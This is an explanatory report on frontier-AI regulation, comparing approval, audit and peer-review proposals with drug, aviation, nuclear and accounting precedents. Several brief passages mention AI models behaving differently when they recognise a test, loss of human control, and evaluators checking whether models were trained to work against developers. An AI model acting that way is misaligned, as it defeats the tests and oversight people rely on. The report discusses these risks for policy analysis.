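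Drug approval starts earlier in a product's life. A company tests a molecule on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to begin trials on people, and may start them if the agency doesn't object within 30 days. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in patients. The FDA can halt any of these trials midway. The company then submits a new drug application with all its results and data on how it makes the drug. FDA reviewers reanalyse the data, normally aiming to finish a standard application within ten months of accepting it. They either approve the drug with an agreed label or send a letter listing what is missing. After approval, the agency can order more trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label or withdraw the drug.

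The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer and the agency first agree on which rules apply. If the design has a feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The manufacturer then uses calculations, ground tests or flight tests to show that the design meets each rule. Company employees authorised by the FAA do much of the checking, a practice that was heavily criticised after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The factory and each aircraft it builds also need their own certificates.

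The FAA can order repairs across a whole fleet or suspend an aircraft's type certificate. It suspended the McDonnell Douglas DC-10's certificate in June 1979, after an engine tore off one of the planes in Chicago and 273 people died. It restored the certificate five weeks later, after investigators had traced the crash to damage done during maintenance.

In all three industries, the applicant produces and pays for most of the evidence, and the product stays off the market until the regulator approves it. But the regulators approve different things: the NRC licenses a particular plant and its operator, the FDA approves a drug for a stated use, and the FAA approves a design that the manufacturer may build thousands of times.

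### Sulfanilamide, thalidomide and the 60-day clock

In 1937 American companies could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. That September the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a raspberry-flavoured liquid. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze. The company checked the taste, smell and appearance but not the toxicity, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. FDA inspectors tracked down most of the remaining stock. They could legally seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol, rather than a "solution".

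The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to file evidence of safety before selling a new drug. They could then start selling it without the FDA's approval if the agency raised no objection within 60 days, a period it could extend to 180.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency, reviewed the application. She thought the safety evidence was inadequate and kept ruling the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. She still had not approved the drug in November 1961, when its German manufacturer withdrew it because doctors had linked it to missing or shortened limbs in newborns. Merrell had meanwhile given more than two million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors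 for what it called investigational use. At least 17 affected children were born in the United States.

After the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, a company could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA had run out of time to review it. The amendments also gave the agency control over trials on people, required researchers to get patients' consent and allowed the government to suspend an approved drug at once if it was an imminent hazard. The most famous addition, a requirement to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug works, had little to do with thalidomide. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and doubtful claims since 1959, and the thalidomide scandal won his stalled bill the votes it needed.

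For AI, the lesson is partly about whether a product may be released when the regulator does not object. American law once let a new drug go on sale unless the regulator objected before a deadline. Thalidomide stayed off the American market because one reviewer kept asking for more information each time the deadline approached. Congress then required explicit approval, so that protection would not depend on having such a persistent reviewer.

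### From the 2023 hearing to the June 2026 order

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 for a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the industry, proposed at the same hearing that an agency like the FDA review AI before large-scale deployment. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and urged the senators to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

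Richard Blumenthal chaired that hearing, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. In September 2023 they published a short framework in which an independent body would license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4. Licensed companies would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents, and the body could audit applicants. The framework set no computing threshold and no standard for models to meet.

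Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 sets the same threshold as California, 10²⁶ training operations, and a penalty of at least $1 million for each day of violation. But the senators dropped the licence, and the bill sets no standard that a model must meet in the Energy Department's evaluation programme. The department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress.

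In early May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, compared a planned executive order to the FDA. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) shows that the two had little in common. Sharing covered models with the government 90 days before launch would have been voluntary. Under a leaked draft, the order could not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The public can comment on the FDA's rules and companies can challenge its decisions in court, but the testing under the order would have been done by the National Security Agency, whose work is secret. President Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony, and said that the order "could have been a blocker".

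He signed a successor order on 2 June that kept the disclaimer of mandatory licensing and shortened the voluntary access period from 90 days to at most 30. The order requires no tests and gives no agency the power to block a model's release, so it is not approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense. The export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market that month relied on a different legal power.

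### What OpenAI and Anthropic would let the government block

On the day of the order, OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The plan would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it has the staff and expertise, but leaves the threshold for "most capable" open. CAISI would examine a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them.

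OpenAI also wants CAISI to have a legal deadline. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty. This resembles the 60-day rule of 1938, except that the FDA could stop a drug's sale by objecting within that period. CAISI would probably miss many deadlines on its present budget of $10 million a year.

The company argues that a new institution should take on duties gradually, and that several sources of expertise are better than "a single institutional gatekeeper". Published warnings would also have some effect, since a company that ignored one would find it hard to explain itself after an accident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the plan, points out that most of what the plan needs to work, including the threshold definitions and the assessors,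 does not exist yet.

Eight days later Anthropic's chief executive asked for the veto. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier AI with cars, aircraft and drugs and takes the FAA as his model. A qualified third party, either a government agency or a private body that the government authorises, would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks:

- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
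- loss of human control;
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the essay came out on 10 June with a more detailed company framework. Under the proposal, the government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the test for blocking as "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". Quartz (2026) reported that civil penalties would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

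The framework covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and have more than $500 million in AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Developers could also qualify by spending more than $1 billion on AI research instead of meeting the revenue test, according to a summary by BestHub. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), on the conservative site Hot Air, objects that Anthropic has circulated sample legislation with the same 10²⁵ figure, although today's frontier models take about 10²⁷ operations. That is a fair complaint about the word "frontier", but whether small companies would be covered depends on whether the legislation also includes the framework's revenue and spending tests.

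On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for legislation. Two of them would change the approval process. Companies would have to assess risks before they trained a frontier model or used it internally, and the government could block those steps as well as a public release. An agency such as CAISI would also set capability thresholds with matching safety requirements, and could stop a model that crossed a threshold without meeting those requirements, even if no harm was imminent.

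Another principle would require companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The company has also moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January.

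Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, liked much of the November essay but told readers to judge Anthropic by what it lobbies for. He said the only federal bill the company had promoted was the October draft, which allows blocking only for imminent catastrophic harm (Common Dreams). The essay contradicts the draft on that point, and Congress will learn which position Anthropic holds when there is a strong bill for it to support or oppose. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that the new Democratic majorities could pass AI legislation but might meet a cold response from the White House.

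Amodei also says that complying with AI regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits. In the older industries, approval has sometimes given companies that protection. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that FDA approval of a high-risk medical device barred patients from bringing most state-law claims over its design. A year later the Court let a patient sue a drug maker over a label that the FDA had approved. A licensing law for AI would need to state whether approval protects companies from lawsuits.

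### Where frontier AI fits the drug model badly

Carpenter and Ezell list conditions that made drug approval workable. The regulator can

- say what the regulated product is;
- identify the firms that make it;
- measure its risks with known methods;
- see that tests are taking place;
- see that development is taking place.

An industry of manageable size, with doctors and insurers who refuse unapproved products, makes all of this easier.

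Frontier AI meets some of these conditions quite well. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, and they are easy to find. Like drug companies, they also depend on a stream of new products. Carpenter and Ezell argue that this gives them a strong reason to keep the regulator's trust, because their future profits depend on its later decisions.

Defining the product is harder for AI than for drugs. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or loosen its safeguards within a week. OpenAI concedes that the law would need clear thresholds for when a new version requires another evaluation. Aviation has the same problem, since manufacturers can get a changed design certified by amending an old certificate, as Boeing did for the 737 MAX with a certificate from 1967.

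Chartering avoids part of this difficulty because a charter applies to the company, whatever models it is building. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, has proposed a charter plan, and the Sanders–Casar bill would also require developers to hold a federal charter. But a regulator can't tell from a charter whether a particular model is safe.

Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that anyone can yet put probabilities on AI's harms. Drug reviewers know that many drugs damage the liver and have standard ways to measure the damage. For a new AI system, even the list of possible harms is uncertain. The harm can also spread to people who never used the system, and responsibility is divided among those who train, adapt, host and use a model. A drug regulator can withdraw a pill by stopping pharmacies from selling it, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are on thousands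 of private computers.

Drug trials are also easier to observe than AI development. Outsiders can follow parts of a trial through hospitals, ethics boards and trial registries, while a developer can train and use a model entirely inside its own data centres. This is a good reason to move the approval gate from release to internal use, as Amodei proposes, but that gate would need inspectors or reporting duties, which the FDA gets partly from medicine itself.

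Carpenter and Ezell say that a simple copy of the FDA would suit frontier AI badly and that governments should experiment and improve their tests first, but they do not conclude that approval is impossible. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, takes a more favourable view of the FDA model in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It emphasises that control over market entry made drug companies produce information that would otherwise not exist, and that the FDA asks both whether a product is safe and whether it works. The AI companies' proposals would test models only for catastrophic risk and let the market judge how well they work, which is closer to the 1938 law than to the one that replaced it.

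### What a clean test can rule out

Risk is hard to measure partly for mathematical reasons. Suppose an evaluator tries 300 times to get dangerous help from a model, and the model refuses every time. If the model gives such help with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when p is 1 percent. The evaluator can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the model gives dangerous help in no more than 1 percent of such attempts.

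After n clean trials, the bound is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Failures at that rate in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
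| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

The bound is only an upper limit on the failure rate, so a model with 300 clean results might never fail. But a model that fails on average once in 10,000 attempts would also get a perfect score on 97 percent of 300-attempt tests.

Drug regulators accept this limit. A trial of 3,000 patients will more often than not miss a fatal reaction that affects one patient in 5,000, and the FDA relies on reports made after approval to find it. This is tolerable because such reactions harm people one at a time and the agency can act after the first few. The catastrophes that the AI bills address would happen in a single incident, so the first failure could be the disaster that the test was supposed to prevent.

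Regulators of reactors and airliners rely on calculated failure rates, because the rates they aim for are too low to demonstrate by observation. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. One NRC benchmark is fewer than one case of severe core damage in 10,000 years of reactor operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating these rates by observation would take 3 billion flight hours or 30,000 reactor-years without a failure. Engineers instead calculate them from the measured failure rates of parts such as pumps and sensors and from how many would have to fail together.

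Such calculations can be badly wrong. Boeing had estimated that a battery on its 787 would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 two of the batteries failed within about ten days, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, and the FAA grounded the aircraft. Engineers can't make the calculation properly for AI, because a neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates.

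AI tests also tend to violate the assumption that trials are independent. An attacker who finds one prompt that works can keep using it, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. These problems affect capability tests less. If a model cannot do the easy steps in making a pathogen, an evaluator can conclude without thousands of trials that it cannot do the hard ones. But as models improve, evaluators lose that reassurance, and the argument for safety has to rest on safeguards and behaviour, where rare failures matter most.

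Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think case-by-case approval would fail because scientists cannot yet tell reliably how dangerous a model will be. In their response to Amodei's November plan, they wrote that they expect companies would continue as before "but now with a stamp of approval". Their argument is strong against an approval process that a developer can pass with a few hundred clean tests, but weaker against one where the regulator may refuse because the evidence is not good enough.

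### How a safety case moves the burden of proof

The safety cases that British offshore operators have had to write since Piper Alpha let a regulator refuse in that way. In a 2024 paper on safety cases for advanced AI, Clymer and colleagues distinguish several arguments a developer could make, including that the model is incapable of causing the catastrophe, that controls around the model would stop it, or that the model can be trusted despite being capable. A run of 300 refusals by the model could support one step in the argument about controls. The regulator could ask what happens in the cases that 300 trials cannot reach, and reject the argument if the developer has no good answer.

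Under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's October draft, the government has to show that a model is dangerous before stopping it. If a safety case is required, the developer has to show that the model is safe. When a kind of harm has never happened, neither side can prove much, so the side with the burden of proof will usually lose. Amodei's capability thresholds fall in between, because the agency would have to show that a model had crossed a threshold and lacked the required safeguards, but not that deaths were likely.

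A safety case can also be persuasive and wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the contractor and the Ministry of Defence had recently finished a safety case for the Nimrod that missed the fire hazard. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for many years, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

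Frontier developers could do the same. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that a law could specify risk reports that a determined company couldn't game. He says Anthropic already wrote one compliance framework for California's law and keeps a separate policy for its real decisions. Reviewers therefore need enough skill and access to find what the developer's argument omits, but government institutes with that ability are still small.

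### The cost of waiting

The usual objection to pre-release approval is that it delays good products. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after the 1962 amendments. Defenders reply that the number had begun to fall earlier and that many of the older drugs were worthless. The FDA later reviewed drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962 and found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Still, some of the delay led to deaths. AIDS patients and their supporters protested at the agency's headquarters in October 1988, and the FDA created faster routes for drugs against life-threatening diseases.

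Amodei accepts the objection for medicines. In the same June essay that cites drugs as a precedent, he complains that candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the approval process, and warns that discoveries made with AI will overwhelm it. He wants the FDA to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some trials. He distinguishes AI itself from the products it helps to create, such as new drugs, where he worries more that regulators will slow progress than that they will miss important risks. But an agency for AI itself would face the same incentives that made the FDA cautious, and limiting it to four risks would only partly restrain it.

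A review as long as a drug's would outlast the commercial life of a frontier model, which companies now replace within months. The proposals with deadlines therefore set them at 30 to 90 days. Reviews this short keep the loss of benefits small, but they also limit the evidence to tests that fit into that time. Patients in a clinical trial receive the drug while the evidence accumulates. Developers could use the waiting period in a similar way, by first giving a model to a small group of vetted users, such as hospitals or security teams, and reporting what went wrong before wider release.

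The other form of the objection is about China. Trump opposes binding rules partly because he thinks the United States would lose its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If American companies held each model back for six more months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer for new models to copy, so the gap might hardly change. This estimate depends on how much Chinese progress comes from imitation, which outsiders find hard to measure.

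One analysis expects that rules restricting computing power, or the use of AI to do AI research, would slow American companies and reduce their lead considerably, though probably not eliminate it. Amodei's proposed waiting period before a new model can help build its successors is a restriction of this kind, so he is asking Congress to accept a greater loss of that lead than drug-style approval before release would cause.

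## Third-party audits and industry peer review

A government that can block a dangerous model still needs someone to examine it first. CAISI has too few people to study every frontier model closely, so many proposals give much of the work to private organisations. Some would have developers hire outside auditors. Others would have AI companies inspect one another, as American nuclear operators have done since the accident at Three Mile Island.

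### Three Mile Island and the Kemeny Commission

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island stopped. The reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure but then stuck open. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Because of misleading readings from other instruments, they also thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Water escaped for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The containment building held in nearly all the radioactive material.

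The same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. Operators there made the same mistake with the cooling but found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to warn its other customers, but it had not done so by the time of the accident in Pennsylvania.

President Carter appointed John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to lead an inquiry into the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The Kemeny Commission reported that October that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures. It blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a belief among companies and regulators that the plants were already safe enough. It wanted the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, evaluate plants independently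 and share lessons from incidents. It also wanted a stronger regulator, with a single administrator replacing the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Carter kept the commissioners but gave their chairman more power in 1980.

### How INPO works

Nuclear utilities announced their plan for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident published its report, and the institute opened in December 1979. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

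About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for a couple of weeks. The team includes INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other nuclear companies. They watch operators at work and in the simulator, follow maintenance jobs and compare what they see with INPO's standards, which describe excellent practice and go beyond the legal minimum. The team presents its findings to the company's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

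INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant, but a bad rating has consequences:

- Chief executives see one another's ratings at a closed annual meeting.
- Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that covers damage to its members' plants, requires INPO membership and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.
- INPO can go over the managers' heads to the company's board, and in the last resort to the NRC.

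INPO keeps its ratings of nuclear plants confidential because, it says, people speak more frankly when their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. NRC staff can read the evaluation reports, but the public cannot, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold other reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. The confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether the ratings are right or whether plants with bad ratings improve.

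The Peach Bottom nuclear plant, where operators slept on duty, shows how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) depends on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little result. After the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut it down in 1987, INPO told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes the episode in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and concludes that INPO's influence rested partly on the NRC's power to punish.

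### The evidence that peer review made reactors safer

Victor credits INPO with improving both safety and economic performance, and the record of American reactors fits his claim. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Output rose from about 56 percent of the maximum possible in 1980 to about 90 percent by the early 2000s. No American power reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island.

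But every American plant joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers have no similar group of plants without it to compare. Several other things also changed:

- The NRC issued a long list of new requirements in 1980, covering control rooms, staffing, training and emergency plans, and stationed inspectors at the plants.
- Many reactors were new, and new reactors shut down unexpectedly more often than those whose owners have had years to fix the faults.
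- From the late 1990s several states opened their electricity markets to competition, and a few large companies bought up reactors. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that these changes raised reactors' operating performance by about 10 percent.
- Owners closed some poorly performing plants, which raised the average of those that remained.

Unplanned shutdowns at nuclear plants fell steeply in the 1980s, before states opened their electricity markets to competition, which therefore cannot explain that fall. Competition may explain part of the later rise in output. Nobody has separated INPO's effect from that of the NRC's new rules.

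Unplanned shutdowns are also a poor measure of disaster risk. Japanese reactors had very few of them in the 1980s and 1990s, but that record did not show what a tsunami would do at Fukushima. In 2002, when Davis-Besse had been a member of INPO for more than 20 years, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. INPO's evaluators and the NRC's inspectors had both missed it.

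INPO probably made reactors safer, mainly by improving training and by spreading news of faults, which the industry had failed to do before Three Mile Island. The evidence does not show that INPO would have worked alone.

### Enron and the overseer of auditors

American accountants tried peer review before the nuclear industry did. From 1977 the big accounting firms reviewed one another's quality controls about every three years, under a Public Oversight Board that the profession paid for. None of the largest firms failed a review.

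Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in off-balance-sheet partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. About a month after the bankruptcy, Andersen announced that Deloitte, a rival, had given it a clean peer review.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced this system for auditors of public companies. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private body whose members the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints. The board writes auditing standards and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and the smaller ones at least every three years. Public companies fund the board through a compulsory fee. The Act also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting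 to the companies they audit. It moved the choice of auditor from a company's executives to a committee of independent directors, though the company still pays the auditor.

The evidence for this reform is better than the evidence for INPO because some foreign governments refused to let the board inspect auditors in their countries, which gave researchers a comparison group. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors the board could inspect were more likely than those it couldn't to warn that a client might fail or had weak financial controls. But overseers can fail too. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges, partly because its staff had used stolen lists of the audits the board planned to inspect.

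The AI bills that license private verifiers resemble the auditing system in place before Enron's collapse more than they resemble the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The lesson from Enron is that auditors need oversight, and that rival firms are a poor choice to provide it when each expects to be reviewed by the others later.

### FINRA and its imitators

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is closer to a private regulator. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public must belong to it. FINRA writes conduct rules, tests brokers before they may work, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. Members' fees pay for most of this. The SEC must approve its rules and can overturn its punishments.

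FINRA's best-known failure involved Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, who ran a huge fraud alongside a member brokerage firm that FINRA and its predecessor had inspected for years. After he confessed in December 2008, a committee of FINRA's board found that examiners had not followed up on suspicious facts they came across.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body modelled on FINRA, as Victor and Bhardwaj both report. Compulsory membership would be the most valuable feature to copy. A brokerage that quits FINRA can no longer do business with the public, but an AI company could quit a voluntary body and keep selling its models. Congress would therefore have to pass a law requiring membership, and a government agency would have to supervise the body as the SEC supervises FINRA. Courts have become stricter about such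 supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not use government power without government supervision.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Auditors can be too close to a company because it pays them. The ties were even closer in aviation, where from 2009 the FAA let a unit of Boeing employees, managed by Boeing, approve parts of the company's designs on the agency's behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

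The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they changed how it handled. Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically, using a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. Late in development, the company gave the software much more control over the tail, and key FAA engineers did not know how powerful it had become. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the crews could not regain control.

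A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a 2012 simulator session, and that the pilot judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the employees in this role who answered said they had experienced undue pressure.

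The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept the delegation system but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must approve the unit's members and assign them FAA safety advisers. It must also review a new safety-critical feature itself before delegating it. Managers who interfere with the unit's members face fines. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act found that Boeing's arrangement still gave managers opportunities to retaliate.

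The AI proposals mostly avoid Boeing's exact mistake because they use examiners from outside the company. But the MAX also illustrates a problem that outside examiners can share. They may know about a danger and not report it when the company controls their careers or their next contract.

### Licensed verifiers in the AI bills

California lawmakers considered two bills on AI auditors in 2025, but neither became law that year. The 2025 version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Developers could have chosen whether to seek certification and from which organisation, and those certified would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol in a public register and follow rules on independence,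 and would have let people report misconduct to the state. It would not have required developers to get audits.

Illinois did require audits, through SB 315, starting in 2028. The International Association of Privacy Professionals thinks that the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, builds on the Illinois law (Tech Times, 2026). The draft would have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to be audited at least twice a year. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* explains that each developer would hire an independent verification organization licensed by CAISI and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. CAISI's director could order an extra audit at any time. Verifiers could not have ties to the companies they audited, and a company that misled its verifier could face a fine of up to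 $1 million a day.

Labour unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours, mainly because it would have overridden some state laws. It would also have had to clear as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors broke it up and put the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on that bill in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined package in December. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will expire with the old Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

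Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have annual independent audits of whether they follow their own safety frameworks, according to BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation. Very large developers would also have continuous assessments by licensed verifiers of whether those frameworks are good enough. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would monitor whether there are enough verifiers, according to PolicyRisk, and breaking an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $10 million or up to ten years in prison.

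A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its safety framework, not whether the framework is any good, so a company that promises little can pass easily. OpenAI's June plan includes an annual audit of mainly this kind, by an auditor the developer retains. The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary adds that such an audit would not test whether the company had left something important out of its public reports or redacted too much.

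Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verification, supports the FRONTIER Act because verifiers would compete to develop better tests while the government held them all to a single standard. The government could also revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved poor. This system has an advantage over writing today's test methods into law. Developers would choose their verifiers, though, so competition could reward the most lenient. Revoking licences works best when bad audits are discovered quickly, but an audit that missed a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe would usually look fine.

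*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would give the private sector a smaller role. ARI asserts that no healthy market of verifiers exists yet, so the government would at first examine every covered developer, using a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervisors at the biggest banks. Private verifiers would join later, and only in areas where the regulator certified that enough qualified ones existed. They could judge whether a developer was following its framework, but the government would always decide whether the framework was adequate, because ARI regards that as a public policy decision.

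The government would need many more expert staff to carry out ARI's proposal for government examiners, so ARI asks for dedicated funding and special hiring powers. If Congress doesn't provide the funding and powers, the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers are likely to do more checking than ARI's examiners.

### Embedded evaluators

While Congress debated, the companies voluntarily began to let outsiders in. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, and can follow a model through training and talk to the people who make decisions about it. An ordinary outside tester usually sees a finished model for a few weeks. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

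On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, and acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic is paying for the work directly while saying that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* adds that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing against significant commercial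 ties of this kind. Andersen's consulting fees from Enron are the obvious precedent, and Sarbanes-Oxley would forbid many similar arrangements between a public company and its auditor.

The terms for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, are much stronger. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the access that its own risk assessors have, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic may require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may object to a redaction in public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that outsiders can examine sensitive evidence that the company could not safely publish, then report their conclusions. Anthropic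 plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's risk report, need the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months to test claims, for example that training did not encourage models to work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

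Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four evaluators are good choices but that their terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. His doubts about Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, matter most for independence. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's assessment, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

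The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, cites people familiar with the negotiations who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The companies have a legitimate worry that an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival, but judging a risk may require the same information.

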